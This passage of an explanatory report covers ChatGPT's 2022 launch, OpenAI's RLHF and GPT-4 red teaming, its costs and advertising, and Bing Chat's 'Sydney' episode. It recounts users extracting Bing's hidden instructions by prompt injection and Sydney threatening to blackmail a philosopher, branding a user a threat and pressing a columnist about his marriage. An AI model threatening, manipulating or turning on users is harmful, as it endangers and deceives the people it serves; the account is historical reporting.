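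The accounts mostly fit together. The failed experiments explain why OpenAI had a nearly finished chatbot available, and the rumour explains why it suddenly needed one within two weeks. The Atlantic's *The World Still Hasn't Made Sense of ChatGPT*, published on the third anniversary of the release, attributed two motives to Altman: to beat competitors and to see how people would use the chatbot. The rumour is probably the main reason for the exact date, though a message from Altman written that week would make the evidence much stronger.

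Kahn raised the more cynical possibility that OpenAI timed the launch to help it raise money. The company was in the middle of a funding round, and documents he saw projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million. OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. People inside the company expected few people to use the demo, which supports OpenAI's account, since a little-used demo would not have impressed investors much.

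### What OpenAI had done to make the model safe

OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), according to its launch post (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The trainers then ranked several possible answers to the same message from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. It then adjusted the chatbot so that its answers scored well with the reward model, and repeated the process several times.

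OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs" but published no measurements with the claim. It gave an example in which a user asked about Christopher Columbus coming to the US in 2015. An earlier model replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. OpenAI also used a separate filter, its Moderation API, to warn about or block some unsafe content, and said the filter would miss some cases and wrongly flag others.

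OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT could still give false answers that sounded plausible, comply with harmful instructions and show bias. The training method was partly responsible. A reward model learns what trainers like, and OpenAI had no source of truth to correct it during this stage. The trainers also preferred long answers that looked thorough, which made the chatbot wordy.

OpenAI had done a good deal of work on what the model would say, most of it before anyone mentioned Anthropic. It had done far less to prepare for what a large public would try to do with the model. Some employees doubted that the product was ready. According to the Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2023), many who were not directly involved, "including those in safety functions", did not realise that the launch had happened. The passage does not name the teams, so it is unclear whether they included the people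 responsible for handling abuse. Even so, a company that wanted its safety staff to watch an experiment closely would have told all of them it was starting.

### What staff expected and what happened

Employees who knew about the launch ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. Brockman announced that ChatGPT had passed one million users within five days.

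On the first day, Turley thought the system that counted users had broken. On the second, he attributed the numbers to a craze among Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he expected interest to fade. According to Mayne, Altman was still predicting that it would fade at the company's Christmas party. *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (HISTORY.com Editors, 2025) cited an estimate by the bank UBS that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January 2023. TikTok had taken nine months to reach that number, and Instagram about two and a half years. The UBS figure is not OpenAI's own count, but even half as many users would have far exceeded what the company had prepared for.

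### Why a free chatbot reached so many people

The model's abilities explain little of this growth. Mayne recalled that GPT-3.5 had been available for months, and that in standard tests ChatGPT looked like "the same thing" with a new interface. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported that OpenAI introduced a closely related model, davinci-003, in the same week as the launch, and that it was also trained with RLHF. OpenAI offered davinci-003 to developers, who paid by the token, and it did not become widely known to the public.

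With ChatGPT, people no longer had to pay or to know how to phrase a request so that a text-prediction program would complete it usefully. "Making it free was a big deal," Turley said in an interview excerpted by Lenny Distilled. He thought that anyone could have built something like ChatGPT, and that it would have taken off even with a slightly worse model.

The effect of the price is hard to separate from that of the interface, because OpenAI changed both on the same day. Early testers had the chat window and still could not think what to do with it, which suggests that the interface alone was not enough. In the first days after the launch, Schulman's Twitter feed filled with screenshots of other people's conversations. Each one showed readers something to try, and they could try it a minute later without entering a card number. A paid product, or one with a waiting list, would have lost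 many of these people.

Many harms from a chatbot depend on how many people use it and who they are. A chatbot that gives false medical answers does more damage when millions of people without technical knowledge can use it, and a student who would never have bought API access could now have an essay written in seconds. OpenAI judged the safety of the release partly by the model, which could understate these harms because a chat version might seem to add little risk if GPT-3.5 was already on sale and had caused no disaster.

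### Servers and abuse monitoring

OpenAI was not equipped for a popular product. Turley said it ran out of GPUs (the chips that run the models) and database connections, some suppliers limited its requests, and ChatGPT was "down all the time". The team put up a page that apologised with a short poem about the outage, and this got the team through the winter break. In another interview, which Willison quoted, Turley said the outages had made him desperate to introduce subscriptions.

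Abuse was a harder problem. Hao and Warzel reported that safety teams pushed to slow down while the product side wanted to build on the momentum. The safety teams worked on getting ChatGPT to refuse certain abusive requests, but struggled to build an automatic way to ban repeat abusers. Without one, users could keep rewording requests that ChatGPT refused. The outages reduced the number of people using ChatGPT, abusers and others alike.

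The strain continued into 2023. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI moved some of its small trust-and-safety staff off other abuse problems to deal with one pressing problem, and that some employees struggled with their mental health. This is the strongest evidence that the hurry harmed safety. Two weeks was too short to build monitoring for a mass audience, and OpenAI had not planned for one. Nobody has shown, however, that OpenAI cancelled a planned test of the model to meet its release date.

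### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI called ChatGPT "the latest step" in its iterative deployment of AI systems. It argued that staff cannot think of everything the public will do, so some faults appear only in use. OpenAI wrote that its experience with GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes computer code, had shaped the safeguards in ChatGPT. It hoped that users would now report problems it did not know about, and offered prizes of up to $500 in API credits for useful feedback. It would then apply what it learned to more capable systems, where mistakes would do more harm.

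Chen added on OpenAI's podcast that no level of ability would convince everyone that a model is useful, so a company that waits for such agreement may wait indefinitely and miss out on feedback. He called this feedback an "integral part" of safety. Turley compared the older way of releasing models to selling hardware, where a company launches rarely and has to get everything right. He argued that frequent updates lower the stakes because the company can withdraw one that goes wrong.

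Capital Brief's *OpenAI turned an accident into a $86 billion startup* said the release was also meant to "drip feed" public awareness of how advanced AI had become. People who used a weak model first would have time to adjust before a strong one arrived.

### What public use taught OpenAI

OpenAI learned from the release that people wanted a chatbot, which neither its testers nor its staff had been able to tell it. It also learned what to build next from users, who first asked for the conversation history that the team had left out. These lessons were commercially valuable but did not make the model safer.

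The safety lessons were less impressive, at least in the first weeks. People who tried to break ChatGPT soon succeeded, but *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, a report published by the education company DeepLearning.AI the week after the launch, concluded that the chatbot had not overcome the weaknesses of earlier language models. OpenAI had listed most of these weaknesses on launch day. Public use did show how often and how inventively people would exploit them, but that knowledge is less useful to a company that lacks the staff and software to respond.

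A limited release could have found many of the same faults. VentureBeat's *Who will compete with ChatGPT?* reported in January 2023 that Anthropic was testing Claude with a closed group through the workplace messaging program Slack, and that Google's AI lab DeepMind was considering a private test of its chatbot, Sparrow. A few thousand varied testers would surely have caught ChatGPT inventing facts or giving in when a refused request was reworded.

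OpenAI had good reason to want more than a small private test. It had tried one and been misled, because the testers were too few, or too much alike, to show that millions of people would find the product useful. A private test would also have revealed little about the product's effect on schools. But OpenAI could have used a waiting list to admit 100,000 people in the first week, as many as its most optimistic employee expected, and then more as its servers and abuse monitoring caught up. It would have learned nearly as much as it did from the full release, a few weeks later. The main loss would have been the sudden burst of attention and the lead over Anthropic that came with it.

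The case for gradual exposure is stronger. If OpenAI had kept to the March plan, many people's first chatbot would have run on GPT-4, and the shock would have been greater. Instead they had a few months with a weaker model, though it is doubtful that this was long enough. The Atlantic reported that many members of OpenAI's alignment team, which works on making models do what people intend, were uncomfortable with how quickly the company launched GPT-4 and built it into other products. They thought their own safety work on it had been insufficient. Iterative deployment requires time between releases to apply lessons from the last one, and ChatGPT's success made that time harder to get.

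### Did the launch start a race?

Other companies reacted within weeks. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red", and by the end of January the Chinese search company Baidu was planning a chatbot for March. DeepMind had described Sparrow as a research model that was not ready for deployment. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still thought it "right to be cautious" but was now talking about a private test within the year. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* said that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". In the same article, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, called the competition "a race to the bottom". Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that said the launch had appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting".

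OpenAI was not solely responsible for this competition. Claude and Sparrow both existed before ChatGPT, and sooner or later some company would have shown that the public wanted a chatbot. If the reports about the rumour are right, OpenAI also hurried because it believed Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot first, when Anthropic was actually waiting. ChatGPT's success then gave every other company a real reason to release quickly.

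A company that withdraws a release after it goes wrong can't undo what competitors have learned from it. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off in December 2022 and fixed the problems users had found, but Google and Baidu would still have known that a free chatbot could attract a million people in five days.

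## What ChatGPT costs to run and how OpenAI charges for it

ChatGPT was free for the million people who signed up in its first five days, and OpenAI paid for the computing behind every answer. When Musk asked about the cost on Twitter, Altman answered "single-digit cents" per chat, Kahn reported. Altman also called the computing costs "eye-watering" and wrote that OpenAI would have to monetise ChatGPT at some point.

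UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January 2023. If each had ten chats a month and each chat cost OpenAI 3 cents, its bill would have been $30 million a month, about as much as it expected to earn in all of 2022.

ChatGPT contributed little to the $544.5 million loss OpenAI projected for 2022, because it was public for only the last month of the year. The documents Kahn saw listed projected costs of $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other operating costs. OpenAI was therefore spending many times what it earned before it had a popular product. It forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024, but its actual 2024 revenue was $3.7 billion.

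### ChatGPT Plus and Pro

OpenAI began charging for ChatGPT in February 2023, about two months after the launch, when it added a $20-a-month subscription called ChatGPT Plus. It kept the free tier. Subscribers could use ChatGPT at peak times, got faster answers and received new features first. OpenAI did not have enough computing capacity, so outages gave users a reason to pay for priority.

With a flat fee, OpenAI earns the same from a subscriber who asks one question a week as from one who asks hundreds a day. In late 2024 it introduced ChatGPT Pro, which offered unlimited use of its latest model for $200 a month, a price Altman had chosen himself. Fortune (2025) reported in January that OpenAI was losing money on the plan because, in Altman's words, "people use it much more than we expected". This was predictable, since the people most willing to pay $200 for unlimited use are those who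 plan to use it heavily.

### What determines the cost of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and the chips running it do roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token, and a model twice the size costs about twice as much to run. Many newer models reduce the cost by using only some of their weights for each token.

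The chips repeat this calculation for every token of the answer. The model must also process the user's question and the earlier conversation, which costs less per token because the chips can work on all of that text at once.

Some models, such as OpenAI's o1, introduced in September 2024, work through a problem in text before they answer. ChatGPT shows the user at most a summary of this reasoning. The hidden text may be several times as long as the answer, and a hidden token takes as much computing as a visible one.

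The cost also depends on how fully the company uses its chips. To produce a token, a chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. A chip answering 50 people at once can fetch the weights once for all of them, which is called batching. Larger batches make tokens cheaper but slow down each person's answer, and they require many people to ask questions at the same time. A company that buys enough chips for its busiest hour will have idle chips at night.

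Suppose a server costs $20 an hour to run. If it produces 20 million tokens in that hour, a million tokens cost $1. If it produces only 2 million, because the model is larger or the batches are smaller, a million tokens cost $10.

### An illustrative bill for the free tier

These two costs, combined with assumed figures for how much people use ChatGPT, can roughly illustrate what the free tier might cost. In November 2026, OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That leaves about 1.08 billion free users. If each sends 100 messages a month and each message uses 500 tokens, each person uses 50,000 tokens a month.

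| Serving cost per million tokens | Cost per free user per month | Cost of all free users per month | Cost of all free users per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.05 | $54 million | About $650 million |
| $10 | $0.50 | $540 million | About $6.5 billion |

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a 10% error in any one changes the total by 10%. The number of free users is unlikely to be wrong by more than a fifth. The cost per token and the number of tokens per message are much less certain. If each message also used 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the monthly totals would rise fivefold, to $270 million or $2.7 billion. Which model OpenAI gives free users and how much reasoning it allows them therefore affect the bill far more than another 100 million users would.

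Outside estimates fall within the range in the table. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) puts OpenAI's spending on free users in 2025 at about $4 billion. All three work with Epoch AI, a research group that has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, estimated $2.9 billion. Divided among the roughly 850 million free users ChatGPT had in early 2026, these estimates come to about 39 and 28 cents per user a month. Both figures are probably somewhat low for 2025, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of that year.

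### Cheaper tokens and higher spending

OpenAI has sharply cut its price per token. In March 2023 it offered developers the model behind ChatGPT for $2 per million tokens, a tenth of what it charged for its earlier GPT-3.5 models. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), wrote that the company could now deliver useful intelligence at "cents per million tokens". She explained that it runs high-volume work on cheaper hardware and saves its best chips for training.

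Total spending rose anyway because people used far more tokens. If the cost of a token falls by 90% while the number of users grows fivefold and each uses six times as many tokens, the bill triples. Usage grows partly because lower prices make it worthwhile to run an agent for hours on a task that would once have cost too much.

OpenAI's inference costs quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Demand exceeded the company's forecasts, so it had to buy more expensive computing at short notice. A product that grows faster than planned can therefore cost more per user, at least until the company arranges cheaper capacity.

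Friar argued that computing drives revenue. OpenAI's capacity, measured by the electricity it needs, grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion, or about $10 billion per gigawatt in each year. She concluded that more computing would have brought in customers faster. The steady ratio fits her argument, but it would look the same if OpenAI had bought computing in proportion to the sales it expected. Much of the capacity also went to research rather than serving customers.

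Friar also wrote that OpenAI must commit to computing capacity years in advance. These commitments put pressure on OpenAI to keep selling, as does its promise to spend $250 billion on Azure.

### OpenAI's accounts

The most detailed figures on OpenAI's finances come from leaked audited accounts. Zitron published the figures in June 2026 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He is a blogger and a harsh critic of the AI industry, but the Financial Times verified the documents. OpenAI declined to comment.

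| Billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Many headlines gave OpenAI's 2025 loss as $38.5 billion. That figure includes a $41.55 billion charge for changes in the value of investors' claims during the year it restructured, partly offset by other adjustments. OpenAI did not spend the money in that charge, so the operating loss of $20.92 billion is a better guide to what the business cost to run.

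OpenAI has grown quickly since then but is still losing money. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, its revenue rose by about half, from $6.7 billion to about $10 billion, and its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. The operating loss is an adjusted figure that may leave out some costs, so it is not strictly comparable with the audited loss for 2025. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* reported that OpenAI was losing $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $1.50. But costs still rose by about $4 billion between the two quarters, more than revenue did.

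OpenAI does not expect to fund itself for years, so investors have to cover the shortfall. In early 2026 it forecast that it would use up $25 billion of cash that year and $57 billion in 2027, and would not take in more cash than it spent until 2030, The Decoder reported. A year earlier it had forecast using up $8 billion in 2026 and $20 billion in 2027.

### How OpenAI accounts for free users

OpenAI has not said where its accounts record the cost of answering free users. It could be in cost of revenue, which covers the direct expense of supplying a product, or in sales and marketing, since the free tier works as an advertisement for the paid one.

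Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* assumed that OpenAI's cost of revenue includes the cost of serving both free and paying users. On that assumption, OpenAI would have kept 43% of its 2025 revenue after those costs, which would be an impressive result. Sevilla and colleagues thought that at least part of the cost of serving free users was counted as marketing. The Information had first reported marketing costs of $300 million for 2024. It later reported $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and described that as nearly double the total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of more than $1 billion. The two reports are consistent if the later one included computing for free users and the earlier one did not.

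The audited accounts give this second view some support. Sacra, an investment research company, put OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion. That is more than OpenAI's entire $7.5 billion cost of revenue, so if the estimate is right, some inference costs must appear elsewhere in the accounts. The marketing line, which grew fivefold in a year, is large enough to include about $4 billion for serving free users.

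The payments to Microsoft are less consistent with the idea that marketing includes most of the cost of the free tier. Only $527 million of OpenAI's marketing costs went to Microsoft, compared with $6 billion of its cost of revenue. If marketing does include most of the free tier, OpenAI must have bought most of the computing for it from other suppliers, although Microsoft was still its largest supplier. OpenAI may well divide the cost of free users between marketing and cost of revenue.

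This uncertainty explains why published profit margins for OpenAI disagree so much.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Treatment of free users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute margin | 52% (end of year) | 70% (October) | Leaves them out |
| Gross margin in the audited accounts | 28% | 43% | Unclear |
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% | 33% | Probably includes them |

The compute margin, an internal figure that Fortune (2025) reported in December, shows that paying customers had become much more profitable to serve. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin fell in the same period and was well below the company's 46% target, which suggests that the growth of the free tier used up much of the gain.

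Thin margins also make it harder to afford safety measures that run all the time. Constantin estimates that OpenAI's monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in needed about 20% more computing. The same increase across all of OpenAI's inference in 2025 would have cut its adjusted gross margin from 33% to about 20%.

### Whether research or inference causes the loss

Obsolete argued that research causes the loss. OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, and without that spending its operating loss would have been $1.7 billion. The cause matters because enough growth will eventually cover the research if customers pay more than they cost to serve, but growth will bring the company closer to bankruptcy if it loses money on each customer.

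Zitron had long argued that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. In *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, he reported that OpenAI spent $5.02 billion on inference at Azure in the first half of 2025. According to The Decoder, he concluded that inference was consuming all of OpenAI's revenue. He also questioned Altman's August 2025 statement that OpenAI was "profitable on inference".

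The audited accounts weaken this argument. Pixel Envy's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* noted that Zitron had earlier put OpenAI's revenue for the first half of 2025 at $2.27 billion. OpenAI would then have needed $10.8 billion in the second half to reach $13.07 billion for the year. But its December revenue was only about $1.7 billion, and six months at that rate would have brought in $10.2 billion.

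The $5.02 billion may be accurate but cover more than answering customers' questions. In 2025, OpenAI's cost of revenue and marketing included $6.6 billion of payments to Microsoft. If $5 billion of that had paid for inference in the first half, only about $1.6 billion would remain for the second, when more people were using ChatGPT. Researchers also run finished models, for instance to produce training data, and OpenAI may count that inference as research spending.

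A stronger objection to Obsolete's argument is that OpenAI cannot stop doing research. Sevilla and colleagues estimated that from 7 August to 11 December 2025, when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model, all of the company's products together brought in about $6 billion and cost $4 billion in inference. Staff, marketing and administration used up almost all of the remaining $2 billion. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5's release, so the model did not earn back even the most recent part of its development cost before OpenAI replaced it.

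This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-5, because some of the research will also benefit later models. But Google arguably overtook GPT-5 within three months, when it released Gemini 3 Pro. A lab that stopped research could make a profit briefly, until its customers left for better models. Research is the main cause of the loss in the accounts, and labs have to keep paying for it to stay competitive.

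Delay is also expensive when a new model is soon overtaken. GPT-5 was the leading model for 18 weeks, and an extra month of testing would have equaled almost a quarter of that time. OpenAI would have had less time to sell its best model before a rival offered a better one, but it would not have lost a quarter of the revenue, because customers would have kept paying for older models in the meantime.

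### The $70 billion and $50 billion run rates

In late September 2026, news reports put OpenAI's run rate at almost $70 billion. On 8 October, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the September run rate was almost $50 billion. Shares in Nvidia, Oracle and other AI companies fell that day.

Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to an attempt to make OpenAI's figures comparable with Anthropic's. Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, and OpenAI normally does not. A CNBC source cited in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) said the higher figure, $68 billion, counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with companies such as Nvidia.

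Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gave another explanation. Investors had an estimate of $40 billion for August, heard from OpenAI that revenue had grown by 70%, and increased the estimate by that percentage. The result is $68 billion, the same figure CNBC reported, which makes this account more believable. In this account the investors made the mistake, whereas Reuters reported that OpenAI itself had indicated the higher number.

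OpenAI's quarterly revenue confirms that the $70 billion figure was wrong by the company's usual accounting. An annual run rate of $70 billion means revenue of $5.8 billion in September. That would leave only about $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion for July and August combined, so monthly revenue would have had to nearly triple in September. A run rate of $50 billion would require September revenue of $4.2 billion, a much more ordinary amount.

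Run rates can also affect when a company wants to launch a product. A launch that adds $500 million to one month's sales adds $6 billion to the run rate, even if many of the new customers later leave. OpenAI was negotiating a funding round at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion when the correction appeared.

### What subscriptions, API sales and enterprise contracts reward

Subscriptions give OpenAI an incentive to keep people from cancelling. PitchBook reported that 41% of subscribers leave within a year, and the company must replace them to keep its subscriber count from falling. New models help it attract and keep subscribers, especially if free users have to wait for them. But because the fee is fixed, OpenAI makes the most from people who value the product and use it lightly, and it can save money by giving everyone else shorter answers or a smaller model.

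Subscribers can also support a large free tier. At a 70% margin, a $20 Plus subscription leaves $14 after computing costs, before OpenAI pays Microsoft its share of revenue. There are about 11 free users for every paying one, and at 50 cents a month each, they cost about $5.40 in total, well under that $14. If each message also used 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, they would cost about $27, more than the full price of the subscription. OpenAI therefore has a strong financial reason to give free users less reasoning, even where more would make answers safer or more accurate.

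OpenAI charges developers for each token they use through its API, so it earns more when their products use a lot of text. Friar wrote that developers' spending rises "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered", but they pay for tokens whether or not the result is useful. Competition limits how far OpenAI can take advantage of this, since a developer can switch to a cheaper model. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win business customers. Price cuts leave less money from each sale for monitoring and other safeguards. OpenAI can also lose revenue when its models refuse a legitimate request, because the developer may take it to another company.

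Enterprise contracts cover whole organisations and usually last longer. Businesses want reliable models, confidentiality and technical support, which encourages careful engineering. They also want agents that can work inside their systems, where a mistake can do more damage than a bad answer from a chatbot. OpenAI's president said in November 2026 that enterprise sales made up most of its revenue. This may make OpenAI less dependent on attracting more free users. But competition for enterprise customers also gives OpenAI a reason to release more autonomous products soon, because Anthropic is already ahead in this market.

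### Advertising in ChatGPT

Of OpenAI's main sources of income, only advertising can make a free user profitable. In May 2024, Altman said at Harvard University that he thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI's business, and that combining it with AI was "uniquely unsettling". Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, called OpenAI's later introduction of adverts the betrayal of a "core promise". Altman's words expressed reluctance more than a promise, but few people who heard them would have expected adverts within two years.

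OpenAI was preparing to sell advertising in late 2025 when competition from Google led it to change priorities. At the start of December, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The Information and The Wall Street Journal reported that he was delaying work on advertising, on shopping and health agents, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He wanted staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better suited to each user. Google had reportedly declared a "code red" over ChatGPT three years earlier.

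The memo shows that OpenAI needed money from its free users but was more worried about losing them. It had about 910 million weekly users in early 2026, The Decoder reported, short of the billion it had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly, announcing its plans on 16 January 2026, about five weeks after it released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

The first adverts appeared in February, in a test with adults in the US who used the free tier or Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI had announced in January that adverts would be labelled and separate from answers, and would not influence what ChatGPT said. Advertisers would not see users' conversations, and users could turn off personalised adverts. OpenAI would not show adverts to people it believed were under 18, or next to conversations about sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. More expensive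 subscriptions would stay free of adverts. The company also said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent using it.

Two days after the announcement, Friar defended advertising as a service to users. She argued that people often come to ChatGPT when deciding what to buy, and that relevant options are valuable to them if "clearly labeled and genuinely useful". This argument is reasonable for an advert next to a question about running shoes, but weaker for people who ask about their debts or their marriage and may tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine.

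Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the decision and explained her reasons in The New York Times that February. She did not object to all advertising and expected the first adverts to follow OpenAI's rules, but she feared that later ones would not, because advertising would give the company a strong financial incentive to override those rules. People had told ChatGPT about their fears, health and relationships partly because they believed it had nothing to sell them, and she thought nobody yet understood how advertisers might use this information to manipulate them. Anthropic, which had its own reasons to criticise the plan as a competitor, mocked it in Super Bowl commercials.

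In August 2026, OpenAI said its advertising business had reached a run rate of $1 billion. In November it introduced tools that let companies manage their presence on ChatGPT, measure how customers respond and use AI agents to talk to potential buyers. It expects advertising to improve its profit margins, but The Wall Street Journal found the advertising results unclear.

A billion dollars a year is about 2% of OpenAI's September run rate, or about 8 cents a month for each of 1.08 billion free users. That would cover the 5 cents in the illustration's cheaper case, but not the 28 to 39 cents that outside estimates suggest for 2025. Sevilla and colleagues thought advertising could eventually bring in $2 billion to $15 billion a year without user growth, or roughly 15 cents to $1.16 per free user a month.

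To reach the upper part of that range, OpenAI would have to show more adverts, charge more for each one or persuade people to use ChatGPT more often. Advertisers pay more when they know more about the viewer, and people who send more messages see more adverts. OpenAI's promises on privacy and time spent therefore restrict the most obvious ways to raise advertising revenue. Outsiders can check whether adverts are labelled, but they cannot easily tell whether OpenAI has started to favour versions of ChatGPT that keep people talking.

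## Bing Chat and Google Bard in early 2023

Google and Microsoft were competing for search advertising revenue long before ChatGPT carried adverts. Google earned most of it, while Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had a few percent of the market. In February 2023, Microsoft told investors that each extra percentage point of search advertising would be worth $2 billion a year. A search engine that could answer questions in conversation was Microsoft's best chance in years to take users from Google, and OpenAI could supply the model.

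Microsoft released a preview of Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT launched. Bing Chat could search the web, pass the results to a language model and return an answer with links to its sources. Nadella said only that it used a "next-generation model". On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of it for five weeks, GeekWire reported.

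Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine. Some Microsoft employees, meanwhile, complained that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. The reported warning suits OpenAI because it places the blame for what followed on Microsoft, but it is also consistent with the dates. Microsoft had a product to launch and did not wait for OpenAI to finish its safety work.

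### OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and says it spent six months making the model safer before release. It asked more than 50 outside experts to attack the model to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red teaming. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) reported that the experts included specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks, who worked with early versions. OpenAI's testers could see more of what the underlying model could do than researchers who had tried to get dangerous information out of ChatGPT, who mostly used the public product with its safety training in place.

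OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks. Without safeguards, GPT-4 gave more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models had. It could help someone try to identify a private individual when combined with outside data. It was not vastly better than earlier models at cyberattacks, but it could make some steps cheaper, such as tricking people into giving attackers access.

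OpenAI then trained the model to refuse such requests more reliably. It kept the RLHF training used for ChatGPT and added a second source of reward. A version of GPT-4 used a set of written rules to classify each answer, for example as a clear refusal, a rambling refusal or an answer with forbidden content. The model received a reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. OpenAI reported that the released GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. This figure does not cover other failures, such as insulting a user who has asked about cinema times.

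The early testing also had a commercial purpose. OpenAI's instructions encouraged testers to "explore and innovate on new potential features and products". Nathan Labenz, an AI researcher who took part, published the instructions, and Sherwood News quoted them. Even so, most of the OpenAI red teamers who spoke to Sherwood News thought the company took safety seriously and had a robust process.

OpenAI also considered whether releasing GPT-4 would make other companies hurry. According to the system card, the company consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that a further six months' delay and a quieter announcement would each reduce the risk. OpenAI released the model in March anyway, but by then the advice was less useful because Microsoft had already shown GPT-4 to the public in Bing Chat and Google had already responded.

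### Sydney

Within days of the launch, users were publishing conversations in which Bing Chat became hostile. Microsoft had codenamed the feature "Sydney" during development, and Bing Chat's hidden instructions included a rule against revealing the name. Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, extracted these instructions on 8 February with a prompt injection, a message written to make a model disregard its rules. Another user, Marvin von Hagen, did the same and posted the results on Twitter. When he later asked Bing Chat for its opinion of him, it searched the web, found his post and called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality".

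Other users had similar experiences. Bing Chat told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail and ruin him, and accused an Associated Press reporter of a murder in the 1990s. In the best-known exchange, a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, it declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his wife. Mollman (2023) reported that the exchange left Roose "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Willison's timeline in *Notes from Bing Chat* dates Roose's article to 16 February, nine days after the launch.

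These replies do not show that the chatbot had feelings or plans. A language model continues the text it is given, which in a conversation includes its own earlier answers. One emotional reply therefore makes another more likely, and the effect can build up over many exchanges. Web search made this worse because Bing Chat could find journalists' articles about Sydney and draw on them in its answers.

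ChatGPT, which came from the same laboratory, rarely behaved like this. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus discussed the difference in an article that Communications of the ACM republished, drawing on the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Narayanan's first suggestion was that Bing ran on a new model, possibly GPT-4, and Microsoft confirmed a month later that it was GPT-4. OpenAI had fitted ChatGPT's safety training to an older model and would have had to repeat much of that work for GPT-4. It is unclear how much of the new training Bing's early version had received, so the hurry is a plausible but unproven cause of Sydney's behaviour.

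### The limits on conversation length

On 17 February, ten days after launching Bing Chat, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 a day. It also made the chatbot end the conversation when someone asked about its feelings. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and lead to answers in an unintended tone.

The limit worked because it cut conversations off before the tone drifted far, but it also made the product worse. A writer for Fortune (2023) was partway through planning a trip to Greece when Bing Chat told him to start a new topic. He called the restriction a "kluge", a makeshift repair that Microsoft needed because it had not tested the product rigorously enough. Many users complained that the chatbot was now useless.

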